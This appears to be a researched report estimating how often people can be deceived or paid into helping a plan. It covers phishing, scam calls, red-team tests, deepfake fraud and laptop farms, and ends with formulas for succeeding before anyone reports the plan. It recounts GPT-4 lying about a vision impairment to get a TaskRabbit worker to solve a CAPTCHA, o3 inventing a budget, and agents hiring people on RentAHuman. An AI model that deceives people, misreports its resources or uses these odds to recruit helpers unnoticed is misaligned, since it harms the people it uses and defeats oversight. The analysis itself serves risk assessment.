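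Screening also distorts the rates measured later in a scam. In the example, 6% of the people who answered the absurd email paid, compared with 1% of those who answered the plausible one. Applying the 6% rate to a broader group of replies would greatly overestimate the number of victims.

In Herley's model, an attacker's profit falls faster than the number of people who would pay, because rarer targets are harder to pick out. In one of his examples, making them ten times rarer cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24. Even a plan with a good average return can fail through bad luck. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim.

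Herley based his argument on a model and a count of emails, and didn't send two versions to compare the profits. In a passage that Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes, he predicts that a less outlandish email would get more replies, including more from people who would pay, but make less profit. Criminals could test this, but they don't publish their results. Scammers might also just copy old emails that seemed to work. That would undermine the idea that each of them plans the screening, but copying what works could lead to the same result.

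Another objection is that the victims are mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers, according to research cited in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* on the security blog flyingpenguin. This is a fair criticism of Herley's phrase "the most gullible", but his model requires only that people who answer an absurd email are more likely to pay than people who answer a plausible one. That could be true even if the people who answer the absurd one are well educated.

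The screening argument also doesn't apply to every low rate in this section. Storm's pharmacy spam required no conversation with the customer, so its operators had little reason to discourage anyone.

### Losses without a count of attempts

Official statistics cover far more fraud than any of these studies, but they can't supply a success rate. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the rise in complaints at 17%. These totals don't show whether criminals made more attempts, succeeded more often or took more from each victim, or whether victims became more willing to report.

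The FBI's 24,768 complaints about business email compromise would imply a 10% success rate if there had been about 250,000 attempts, and 0.1% if there had been 25 million. Both calculations wrongly assume that every complaint records a successful fraud and that every successful fraud leads to a complaint. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints, the most of any category, and some presumably came from people who had recognized the fraud. Many victims never report anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' fraud reports separately, also has no count of attempts.

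The FBI's first figures on AI also can't show whether AI persuades a larger share of the people it contacts. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that complaints mentioning AI involved almost $893 million in losses. That is about $39,900 per complaint, close to the average of about $39,100 for the roughly 453,000 complaints about cyber-enabled fraud. It is also twice the average for all internet crime, but fraud is the right comparison. Even that comparison is loose, because the two groups may contain different mixes of scams.

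There was about one fraud complaint for every 750 US residents in 2025. Most residents probably received many fraudulent messages that year, so the success rate per message must be far lower than one in 750, unless the great majority of victims never complained.

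## Phone calls, impersonation and red-team tests

Bulk fraud pays off if anyone responds. An attacker who needs access to one particular company has to identify its employees, learn something about them and often talk to them. This takes much more effort per person and seems to work more often, although part of the difference in success rates comes from what the testers asked for and whom they counted.

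### A scam call to 3,000 office phones

For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called 3,000 randomly chosen staff and faculty work phones at Arizona State University during one working week in March 2017, without the recipients knowing about the study. An automatic dialler played a recorded message that asked the listener to press 1 to continue. A second message asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number, which thieves can use for identity fraud. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a key, then explained that the call was part of a study.

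The researchers divided the phones into ten groups of 300 and gave each group a different version of the call. In seven versions, the caller claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and mentioned a lawsuit or an unclaimed tax return. In the other three, the caller claimed to be on the university's payroll staff and mentioned withheld pay or a bonus.

Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Some typed false numbers, so the researchers subtracted the 37 who said in a follow-up survey that the call hadn't convinced them. That leaves 111 people (3.7%), whom the paper calls "possibly tricked". This rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.3% across the groups.

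| Feature | Versions compared | Possibly tricked | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | IRS / employer | 0.5% / 6.5% | Yes |
| Area code | Washington, DC / toll-free | 0.7% / 4.0% | Yes, narrowly |
| Gender of voice | Male / female | 0.7% / 3.3% | No |
| Name on the display | None / payroll-sounding name | 7.0% / 10.3% | No |
| Type of voice | Synthetic / recorded human | 0.7% / 2.0% | No |
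| Accent | Indian / American | 1.0% / 2.0% | No |
| Motive | Reward / fear | 3.2% / 3.8% | No |

The claimed identity mattered most. In the survey, most people who gave a reason for doubting the IRS calls said that the IRS doesn't make such calls or that they already knew about the scam. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the employer calls came from a local area code and the IRS calls in that row came from a Washington one. The gap was still large when the IRS call came from a local number, which tricked 2.0% of recipients, compared with 7.0% for the comparable payroll call. It might have been larger if the researchers had used the real name of the university's human resources department, but the department objected, so they invented a "W-2 Administration", named after the US wage-tax form.

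The paper's abstract instead singles out spoofed caller ID (a false name or number on the phone's display), but the paper's own tests don't support that. Adding a payroll-sounding name tricked ten more people out of 300, which could easily be chance. But groups of 300 are too small to rule out real effects of this size, so a "no" in the table means the effect is unknown.

All these rates are per phone called, and the vast majority of calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who listened was probably several times higher. For example, if one call in four had reached a listener, the average of 7.8% across the three employer groups would mean the calls tricked 31% of listeners. Of the people who pressed 1, 58% then entered digits.

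The journalism school identified the scam less than three hours after the first calls and later emailed a warning to its staff. After about four and a half hours, the university's telephone office began blocking some of the calls because so many at once were overloading its lines. Complaints to the ethics board then stopped the study for about 12 hours. The researchers could ask the telephone office to unblock their calls, but a real scammer might never have reached all 3,000 phones.

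Unlike a recording, a human caller (or now an AI one) can answer questions and calm someone's doubts. Tu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which live callers got 32% of 50 employees to give out their online banking username and password. The callers were coworkers whom the employees already knew, so the result doesn't apply to calls from strangers.

### Live callers at DEF CON

The main public source on live calls by strangers is a contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman, 2010) describes the 2010 contest. Fifteen contestants each had two weeks to research an assigned company from public sources, then 25 minutes to phone its employees. They scored points for obtaining facts such as which web browser the company used or who supplied the cafeteria. The rules banned asking for passwords or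 financial details, or targeting government agencies, schools or banks.

The contestants made 135 calls and got information from 14 of the 15 companies. Only 11 employees resisted, equivalent to 8% of the calls. Some calls presumably reached nobody, so the share of people who resisted must have been higher. According to a press report by Higgins (2010), nearly 90% of the targets opened a web address that the caller gave them.

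That 90% is consistent with the 3.7% from the university experiment. The contestants were live callers who had done research, and they asked for things that seemed harmless. The 90% also leaves out everyone who didn't pick up the phone, and probably everyone whose call ended before the contestant mentioned the address.

When an employee refused, the contestant could call again and reach someone else, and this worked every time. At the one company where several employees in a row resisted, contestants still got their answers after three calls. Most of the successful calls went to call centres, where many agents answer the same number. Unless agents record refusals where their colleagues can see them, the next agent won't know about the earlier attempt, whereas a lone accounts clerk would remember it.

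Employees who wanted to help but didn't know the answer were a more common obstacle than suspicious ones, and many of the employees who resisted were just impatient. Simple checks stopped some callers. More than once, a contestant posing as an employee gave up when asked for a staff ID number, though more experienced contestants sometimes got past that too.

The 2016 contest targeted information security companies, whose staff should be harder to fool. According to Social-Engineer, LLC's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016), 14 contestants scored 4,352 points on 160 calls, or about 27 points per call. Getting someone to open a web address earned 26 points, and most facts earned 6 to 10. The average call therefore earned about as much as getting someone to open one address, or learning three or four smaller facts. A few very good contestants may have raised the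 average, but many contestants had never tried such a call before.

These contests are good evidence that employees readily give strangers information that looks harmless, but weak evidence about passwords or payments, which the rules excluded. They are also a poor way to compare companies, because so much depends on the contestant. Dark Reading's *Retail Fail* (2012) reports that Walmart resisted best in 2011 and did worst of ten companies in 2012. The organisers warn that differences between years don't support a statistical comparison.

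A newer phone contest at DEF CON had a similar result. In IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, one of the contest's facilitators says that all 14 teams in the most recent round achieved at least some of their objectives. This is a 100% success rate per team, but the number of calls is unstated.

### One email in ten, eight organisations in ten

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, tests the defences of organisations that ask for it. CISA's *Phishing*, a short summary of the results, reports that one in ten test emails led a user to open a malicious attachment or interact with a malicious link, and that eight in ten organisations had at least one victim.

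Both figures can be true because one counts emails and the other counts organisations. Suppose CISA sent 20 emails to each of ten organisations, and 20 of the 200 emails worked, fooling people at eight of the organisations. The success rate would be 10% per email and 80% per organisation. As with the one-month and eight-month click rates at UC San Diego Health, the right figure depends on whether the attacker needs one particular person or anyone at the organisation.

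The two figures also suggest that organisations differ. If every email had the same 10% chance of success, about 15 emails would be enough to produce a victim in 80% of organisations, and 50 would produce one almost everywhere. CISA probably sent more than 15 to many of them, so either some organisations have much better filters or more careful staff, or some of the tests were very small.

An organisation can also have a victim without suffering a breach, because software can still block the attack after the click. In CISA's tests, defences at the edge of the network let through 70% of malicious files and links, but protection on the computers themselves let through only 15%.

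Of the employees who fell for the email, 84% did so within ten minutes, according to a notice reposted in State of Oregon's *CISA Releases Phishing Susceptibility Infographic*. The summary instead states that 84% of employees "took the bait" within ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with one email in ten working. Only 13% of targeted employees reported the attempt, close to the 10.5% in Fortra's much larger set of campaigns. Most victims will therefore have acted before a report could lead to a warning.

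CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives links in spear-phishing emails a "success rate" of 26.3% across 145 assessments. But the rates for all the ways of getting in add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the successful entries. The percentages exactly fit a total of 327 successes, 86 of them from spear-phishing links. If CISA counted each method at most once per assessment, which is a guess, such links worked in 59% of assessments. That would still be a rate per organisation.

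### What happened to 20 chosen targets

Two of CISA's red-team reports state how many people the team approached. In 2022 a team sent tailored emails to seven employees of a large infrastructure organisation, and corresponded with some of them before making its request. Two complied, and each gave the team access to a computer. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later test of another organisation, in which the team approached 13 employees and one complied.

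Together that is three people out of 20, or 15%. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, and pooling two different organisations is crude. These results don't show that research and tailoring do better than the 10% from CISA's ordinary tests, but they don't rule out a large improvement.

The outcome at both organisations depended on more than those employees. At the first, the team used its access to find more people to target, and one of them complied too. CISA doesn't say how many people the team tried in that round, so this success can't be counted in the rate. The team later reached computers connected to two sensitive systems, but a request for a second login code kept it out of one system, and it ran out of time on the other.

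At the second organisation, a technical control blocked the attack even though the employee had done what the team wanted. The team then got in through a backdoor left on a web server during earlier security testing. An estimate based on the emails alone would have correctly counted the email attack as a failure but missed the later break-in.

### The help desk

Much of the public concern about voice attacks comes from a few expensive incidents, several of which involved help desks. A help desk resets passwords and login devices for employees who are locked out. Because these callers can't log in, staff can't confirm their identity in the usual way. Nearly all the callers are genuine, and every extra check delays their return to work.

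In September 2023, attackers broke into two US casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Caesars told the SEC that the attack on it began with social engineering of its outside IT support company. In the widely repeated account of the MGM attack, someone called the help desk, posed as an employee and got login access. That account comes from people claiming to speak for the attackers, so the details are uncertain. If it is right, the help desk did not check by calling the real employee back on a number already on file. MGM put the cost at about $100 million.

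The clearest evidence about what an agent did comes from a lawsuit. Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, suffered a similar attack in August 2023 and in 2025 sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk. According to Clorox's complaint, the agent gave the caller a new password without asking for any proof of identity. Cognizant denies responsibility. If the allegation is true, the attacker didn't need to be especially persuasive.

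Executives at the British retailer Co-op told members of parliament that in April 2025 someone impersonated an employee and got the employee's account reset by answering security questions. Security questions aren't an independent check, because the caller supplies the answers and may have researched or stolen them. Calling the employee's registered phone would have been an independent check, unless the attacker had changed the number or taken control of the phone.

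Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, was attacked the same month and expected to lose about £300 million in profit as a result. Its chairman told the same members of parliament that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. He didn't say what the attackers had asked for or what check they had passed, so this well-known case provides only limited evidence about human error.

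### The Arup video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO) and asked for secret transfers of money. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the CFO and several colleagues. The attackers had faked them with AI. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

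The employee had doubts and probably took the video call as confirmation. But the people asking for the money had also set up the call, so it was no more independent a check than a reply to the original message. The employee discovered the fraud later by contacting head office. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the fraud, however realistic the faces on the call were.

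The case shows more about payment controls than about how convincing faked video is. One employee could apparently send a very large sum in 15 payments before anyone stopped it. A second approver might have helped, but only if they had contacted the finance chief separately.

### Why incidents can't supply a rate

Like the FBI's complaint totals, incident reports leave out most failed attempts. A help-desk agent who doubts a caller and hangs up may not record the call. The company has little reason to publish a failed attempt, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident only if it would matter to investors.

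Failed calls sometimes become public when they are unusual. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice, and exposed the caller by asking about a book the real chief executive had recommended. This made the news because the fake voice was a novelty, so it doesn't help us count the ordinary calls that failed.

This selection also gives a distorted picture of successful attacks. Large companies with heavy losses get the most attention, and victims have an incentive to describe the attacker as sophisticated. Someone who knows social engineering only from the news could easily conclude that a skilled caller nearly always succeeds.

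CISA's *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign 2011 to 2013* is a rare account of a real campaign that includes near misses. Of 23 known target organisations, the attackers definitely got into 13. Another three were near misses, and for eight the depth of the intrusion is unknown. These add up to 24, so one of the counts must be wrong. The success rate was at least 54%, and could be close to 90% if the attackers got into the eight unclear cases. These rates are per organisation, and they leave out any target that deleted the emails without telling anyone.

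Recent industry figures have the same limitation. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites the security consultancy Mandiant's finding that vishing overtook email phishing as a way into organisations in 2025. This could reflect more calls, a higher success rate per call or less success with email. Attackers may well be moving to the phone, since a call doesn't have to pass a spam filter.

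*Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that phishing was again the most common entry route in break-ins handled by Cisco Talos, a security research group. In early 2026, it accounted for more than a third of the cases where Talos could identify the route. Over the same period, attacks on flaws in internet-facing software fell from a peak of 62% of cases to 18%, partly because companies had installed emergency patches.

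That drop alone could explain phishing's return to first place. Suppose 62 of 100 break-ins used software flaws, 20 used phishing and 18 used something else. If the number using software flaws fell to 8 and the others stayed the same, phishing's share would rise from 20% to 43%, even though attackers had tricked the same number of people.

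## Paying people instead of deceiving them

Success rates for phishing and scam calls may overstate how hard it is to get people's help when a planner can pay for it. The evidence shows that people are willing to take surprising risks for small sums, but it is much less clear how often paid helpers finish the job.

### A dollar to run an unknown program

The clearest measurement, from September 2010, comes from *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011). The researchers offered money to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to download a program and run it for an hour. They didn't explain what the program did, and participants had no way of knowing it was harmless. The researchers reposted the task each week for five weeks and raised the payment each time.

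| Payment | Viewed the task | Ran the program | Share of viewers who ran it | Share of runners who completed the hour | Share of submitted payment codes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% | 59% | 47% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% | 63% | 28% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% | 81% | 13% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% | 82% | 15% |

Offering even one cent got a larger share of people to run a program than the Storm botnet's fake greeting cards, which got about 8% of visitors to do so. But money explains only part of the gap, because the Mechanical Turk users had come looking for paid work and a consent form told them that this was research.

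The effect of price is also uncertain, because the highest price came last, when the task may already have had a good reputation. Christin and colleagues noticed that workers' forums rated it as legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag it. Some of the rise from 22% to 43% could therefore reflect trust. That would still favour a planner who pays, since paying promptly builds a kind of trust that a phisher can't easily get.

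Ignorance doesn't explain the results, since about 70% of the people who answered a follow-up survey understood that running unknown programs was dangerous. Roughly half of the downloads requested administrator access, which triggered a security warning on newer Windows systems, but this made no measurable difference.

The work was less reliable than the headline rate suggests. At one dollar, about 35% of viewers ran the program for the full hour. One in seven of the payment codes submitted at that price was false, and the researchers caught these only because the program issued a code they could check, which most errands don't have. This was also about the easiest job anyone could offer, since it required no travel, skill or second day of work.

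### When AI agents asked for help

The best-known case of an AI enlisting a person comes from an early 2023 test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran the test before the model's release. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the web browser for the model. The test shows that an AI could enlist a person this way, but one worker doing one small job is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. Payment also didn't remove the need for deception, because the worker asked why the customer needed help.

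A longer attempt took place in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers pursue goals over weeks. Four agents decided to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. They had no budget, although one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented one. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, from the group that runs the experiment, records much of what they asked for:

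- **A venue.** The agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days and booked nothing. One negotiation ended when the price turned out to be $7,500, and the Oakland library didn't reply. By day 20 the staff had told them to give up and pick a park.
- **A host.** One agent emailed two people who had already signed up for the event, and both agreed. A third person had meanwhile answered another agent's tweet, and she hosted it.
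- **Guests.** 23 people came.

The staff also supplied someone to livestream the event, and a visitor to the project's chat offered to make a phone call that the agents couldn't make. The agents failed to open some accounts because they had to provide a phone number or proof of identity. They also spent four days looking for a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. Newer models should waste less time like that, but they still can't ensure that a library replies to an email.

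A second event, in June 2026, came together much faster. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), an AI-written summary that warns of possible errors, a newer group of agents had a paid venue on the first day and held the event five days later. Larissa Schiavo, the host from 2025, worked with them from the start. She offered two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. The agents probably avoided the earlier trouble with the venue because someone with contacts and a legal identity handled it. More than 70 people had said they would attend, and 15 of them did, or about one in five.

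### Marketplaces where an AI can hire

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, by the company's own count.

Finding willing people there seems easy. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 public listings about two weeks after the launch. The median listing offered $25 per worker and had 29 applications. Suspicious work also drew applicants. One poster wanted someone to represent another person's profile in job interviews and daily team calls, and a related listing from the same poster received 72 applications.

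It is much harder to tell what happened after people applied. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any slot. Mehta and Deshkumar report that workers filled 0.8% of the available slots, but another of their totals implies 2.4%. Neither figure can be used as a success rate, because a few listings with hundreds of slots for trivial social media tasks dominate the total, and many listings were only days old. Some completed work may also be missing from the data. One of the researchers applied for a task, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

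Later evidence has the same gap. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them, though YeckehZaare cautions against counting these as failed work. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty then and still were in August.

YeckehZaare mainly studies what workers must do to prove they did the job. Of the 779 listings that advertised an actual task, 37% required a photo, 31% proof of identity, and 19% repeated work or checks over time. A requester who can't visit the site has little choice but to ask for such proof, but providing it takes effort, may deter some applicants, and leaves a record of who did what.

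Much of this market may also be people hiring people. About a third of the February listings came through channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too. In May, 72 of the 779 listings were labeled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 appeared under only 20 display names, and the labels are unreliable. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, mentions live deployments such as an AI-managed laundromat and presents them as a way to learn how agents "recover from operational failures".

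Nobody has published how often people hired by AI agents finish the job properly, or how long those jobs take. Experiments in which an AI asks for a donation or a petition signature don't fill this gap, because granting those requests takes only a moment.

### North Korea's remote workers

The best evidence on long-term cooperation comes from a fraud in which North Korean IT workers pose as US residents, get remote jobs at US companies and send most of their wages to the regime. Employers usually receive real work in return, which gives them less reason to look closely.

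The security company Nisos (2026) obtained figures for one group of up to 22 people, who sent 166,893 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025, took part in 21,645 interviews and received 76 offers. That is about one offer per 2,200 applications, or one per 285 interviews. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives the rate per application as 0.35%, but that is the rate per interview, which is nearly eight times higher.

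These rates don't show how often employers detected the deception, because honest applicants also face many rejections and Nisos has no comparison group. The interview count may include several rounds for the same job. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, which counts only first interviews, links more than 130 identities to over 6,500 interviews at more than 5,000 companies. An offer also doesn't guarantee a year of employment.

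The group succeeded through volume, as spammers do, but each attempt took far more work than sending a spam message. Each operative averaged about five interviews per working day. They already used AI to write résumés and suggest answers during interviews, so their results aren't a baseline for people working without AI. The effort was still worthwhile, because each person averaged 3.5 offers in about nine months, with salaries from $55,000 to $230,000.

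After a job offer, the scheme needed people inside the United States, because employers ship laptops to a home address and some require a drug test. According to Nisos, the group offered American helpers $300 to take a drug screening, or half the salary to act as the visible employee, and often approached people in financial trouble. Stolen identity material cost less, at $20 to $200 per item according to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*.

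Some of these helpers cooperated for a long time. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes Matthew Knoot, who hosted company laptops at his homes in Nashville for about a year, and Erick Prince, who spent about four years helping North Korean workers get and keep jobs. The workers paid Knoot $15,100, or 6% of the wages in his case, and Prince $89,000, or 9% of the wages in his. Each man received 18 months in prison. They were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months.

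Christina Chapman earned more from a similar operation in her home, charging the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports a 60-month sentence for Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities to the workers.

The prosecutions continue. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents raided more than 40 residences in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

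A helper gives a remote plan a physical address and someone to act in person, but also gives investigators a place to search. Knoot's part ended when the FBI searched his home. Court records leave out helpers whom investigators never found, and nobody outside the scheme knows how many helpers there are, so the eight sentences can't be turned into a detection rate. Prince's four years show that exposure can come much too late to stop a plan.

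### What the helper knows

The Justice Department says the North Koreans used both "witting and unwitting third parties". Whether helpers know about the plan affects how much their help costs and how it can go wrong.

A paid helper who knows the plan's purpose can refuse at the outset or charge for the legal risk. If they take part, they have a reason to keep quiet, at least until they are arrested and can gain by cooperating with the police. A helper who doesn't know the purpose may accept an ordinary wage, but they have no reason to protect the plan and may mention the strange job to a friend or stop when they learn more.

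Many helpers seem to fall in between. Most of the surveyed Mechanical Turk workers knew that unknown programs were dangerous and ran this one anyway. According to court documents, Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities, which is enough to recognise a fraud but not to know that the money went to North Korea.

Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes a newer approach in which North Korean IT workers recruit freelancers, often on low incomes, to lend out their verified accounts. The account holder usually keeps 20% of the earnings. Only some appear to know what they are part of. One recruit in Ukraine asked how the arrangement would make money, and later handed over an ID document. The freelance site blocked her account after the North Korean worker had worked through it for at least 19 hours. Heiner found recruiting messages sent in bulk,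 but there appears to be no public count of recipients, so the share who agreed is unknown.

### Where payment helps a plan

Payment helps most when many strangers could do the job and the requester can easily check the result. For such a task, a phishing click rate greatly underestimates how many people will cooperate. The Mechanical Turk range of 20% to 43% of people who view an offer is a better starting point. A typical listing draws 29 applicants, so a requester can lose most of them and still get the job done.

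Paying people helps much less when the plan needs a particular clerk or manager, who would recognise the offer as a bribe. Payment can also add steps. A venue may want a signature, and as JURIST points out, no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire. An agent may therefore need a human or a company to act for it before it can hire anyone else.

An estimate for a paid step should include three separate probabilities: that someone suitable accepts, that they do the work properly and on time, and that they tell someone else about it. Only acceptance has much data behind it. A planner who needs one errand done by Friday can be fairly confident of finding someone who agrees to do it, but has no measured rate for whether that person will do it.

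## Working out the odds for a whole plan

A click rate or an acceptance rate estimates the chance that one person will go along with one request. Many plans need several people to cooperate, and any of them may report the plan. Combining the rates takes simple arithmetic, but it is harder to choose rates that fit the plan and to notice when one person's response affects another's.

### One human step

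The chance that a single human step succeeds is:

p = delivery × attention × compliance × passing any independent check

Delivery is the chance that the request reaches the person, and attention is the chance that they take it up in time. Compliance is the chance that they then do what it asks. The last factor is the chance that the request passes an independent check, such as a call to a known number, and it equals 1 if nobody checks. Each factor covers only the requests that got past the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance that the step succeeds. With invented values of 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 1.8%, even though the lowest factor is 20%.

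Published rates usually combine several of these factors, so it is easy to count one of them twice. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked in 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that tracked opening, they opened 35%. Multiplying the two rates to get 4.4% would count opening twice, because the 12.5% is a share of all emails sent, including those never opened.

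The rate also has to be for the specific action the plan needs. In the campaigns that asked for login details, only 3.0% of recipients entered them, so the estimate for a plan that needs a password should start from 3.0%, not 12.5%. For paid work, compliance means both accepting the job and doing it properly.

Simulations are least informative about delivery, since they normally bypass the spam filter. Even then, some messages don't arrive. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed staff at a German university that had exempted the messages from its filter, and 89.5% arrived. Some of the addresses, collected from public web pages, were probably out of date.

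### Any one person, one named person, or several

The odds of the whole plan also depend on how many people have to act and whether anyone else could take their place. The same experiment gives three values of p: click rates of 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for messages personalised by AI and 24.2% for messages personalised by a person. The 10.0% is per message sent and the other two are per message delivered, which makes little difference here. The last column of the table uses an invented rate of 90%, far above anything in the phishing data.

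| Plan | Chance of success | p = 3.9% | p = 10.0% | p = 24.2% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 50 people will do | 1 − (1 − p)^50 | 86% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One named person must act | p | 3.9% | 10% | 24% | 90% |
| Five named people must all act | p^5 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.08% | 59% |

Raising p from 3.9% to 24.2% barely changes the first plan, which was already likely to work. It makes the five-person plan about 9,000 times more likely to work, but that plan still fails more than 99.9% of the time. For the five-person plan to have an even chance, each person would have to comply 87% of the time.

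So classifying the plan correctly is usually more useful than refining p. A plan that seems to need five particular people may need only one person in each of five roles. If ten people could fill each role, and each has a 24.2% chance of complying, the plan's chance of success rises from 0.08% to 72%. It is just as easy to overestimate how many people could fill a role. A company may have 5,000 employees, but if only two can change a supplier's bank details, n is 2 for that purpose.

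### Adding the chance of discovery

Contacting 50 people also gives 50 people the chance to raise the alarm. Suppose each contact ends in a success with chance c, in a report with chance r, and otherwise in nothing, and that the first report ends the plan. Contacts that end in nothing don't decide the outcome. Among the rest, a share c/(c + r) are successes, so the chance of getting k successes before the first report is:

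(c / (c + r))^k

If c and r are both 10%, the chance is 50% for one success and 3% for five. The formula leaves out the number of people contacted because it assumes the sender can keep going until the plan succeeds or someone reports it. The chance is lower if the list of people is limited. Adding a 10% reporting rate to the plan with ten candidates for each of five roles cuts its chance of success from 72% to about 16%.

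Only the ratio of c to r matters here, so a sender who becomes twice as persuasive gains nothing if people also report twice as often. Something as simple as a reporting button can change the ratio. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) describes tests by the security company F-Secure on 82,402 people at four organisations. One organisation was still adding a reporting button to its email program. Staff with the button reported 44% of the test messages, and staff without it reported 11%. At a success rate of 10%, that difference would cut the chance of a success before the first report from 48% to 19%. The two groups that got the button first may not have been typical, but the other organisations showed a similar gap, with 47% reported where everyone had a button and 13% where nobody did.

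Data from the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied allow one rough test of the formula. Employees there clicked on 10.4% of messages and reported 9.6%, so the formula predicts that a report will come before the first click in 48% of campaigns. A report came first in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training group. That is a reasonable match, but with only 33 campaigns, a fairly bad formula could have matched too.

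### What 15 months of messages showed

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, provides the best data for both halves of the calculation. The researchers worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, at random times. Five linked to a fake website and three carried an attachment. The company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). It also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails.

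| Outcome | Share of messages | Share of employees, at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 5.7% | 32.1% |
| Took a dangerous action | 4.1% | 25.4% |
| Reported the message | 9.4% | Up to 29% |

(The last figure is the share who reported any email, including real ones.)

If every message had carried the same independent 5.7% risk, 37% of employees would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 32%, so the "any one of n" formula was somewhat too high but not badly wrong. Part of the gap arises because only two-thirds of the employees saw a warning banner on the simulated emails. Calculating the two groups separately lowers the prediction to about 35%. The remaining gap probably reflects differences between people, since repeated clicks by the same person don't raise the share who ever click.

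The banners also make the headline rate of 5.7% a poor input for other companies, because it combines two groups with different click rates. Employees without a banner clicked on about 10% of messages, and those with one clicked on 3% to 4%. An estimate for a company without banners should start from the 10%.

Over the whole study, the rate of dangerous actions (c) was 4.1% and the rate of reports (r) was 9.4%. At these rates, the chance of one dangerous action before the first report is about 31%, and the chance of five is 0.3%. Employees without a banner had a dangerous-action rate of 7.6%, which raises these chances to 45% and 2% if they reported at the average rate.

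About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Their figures imply a 93% chance of such an early report if 25 people report the email but 57% if 8 do, so "very probably" fits only the upper end of the range.

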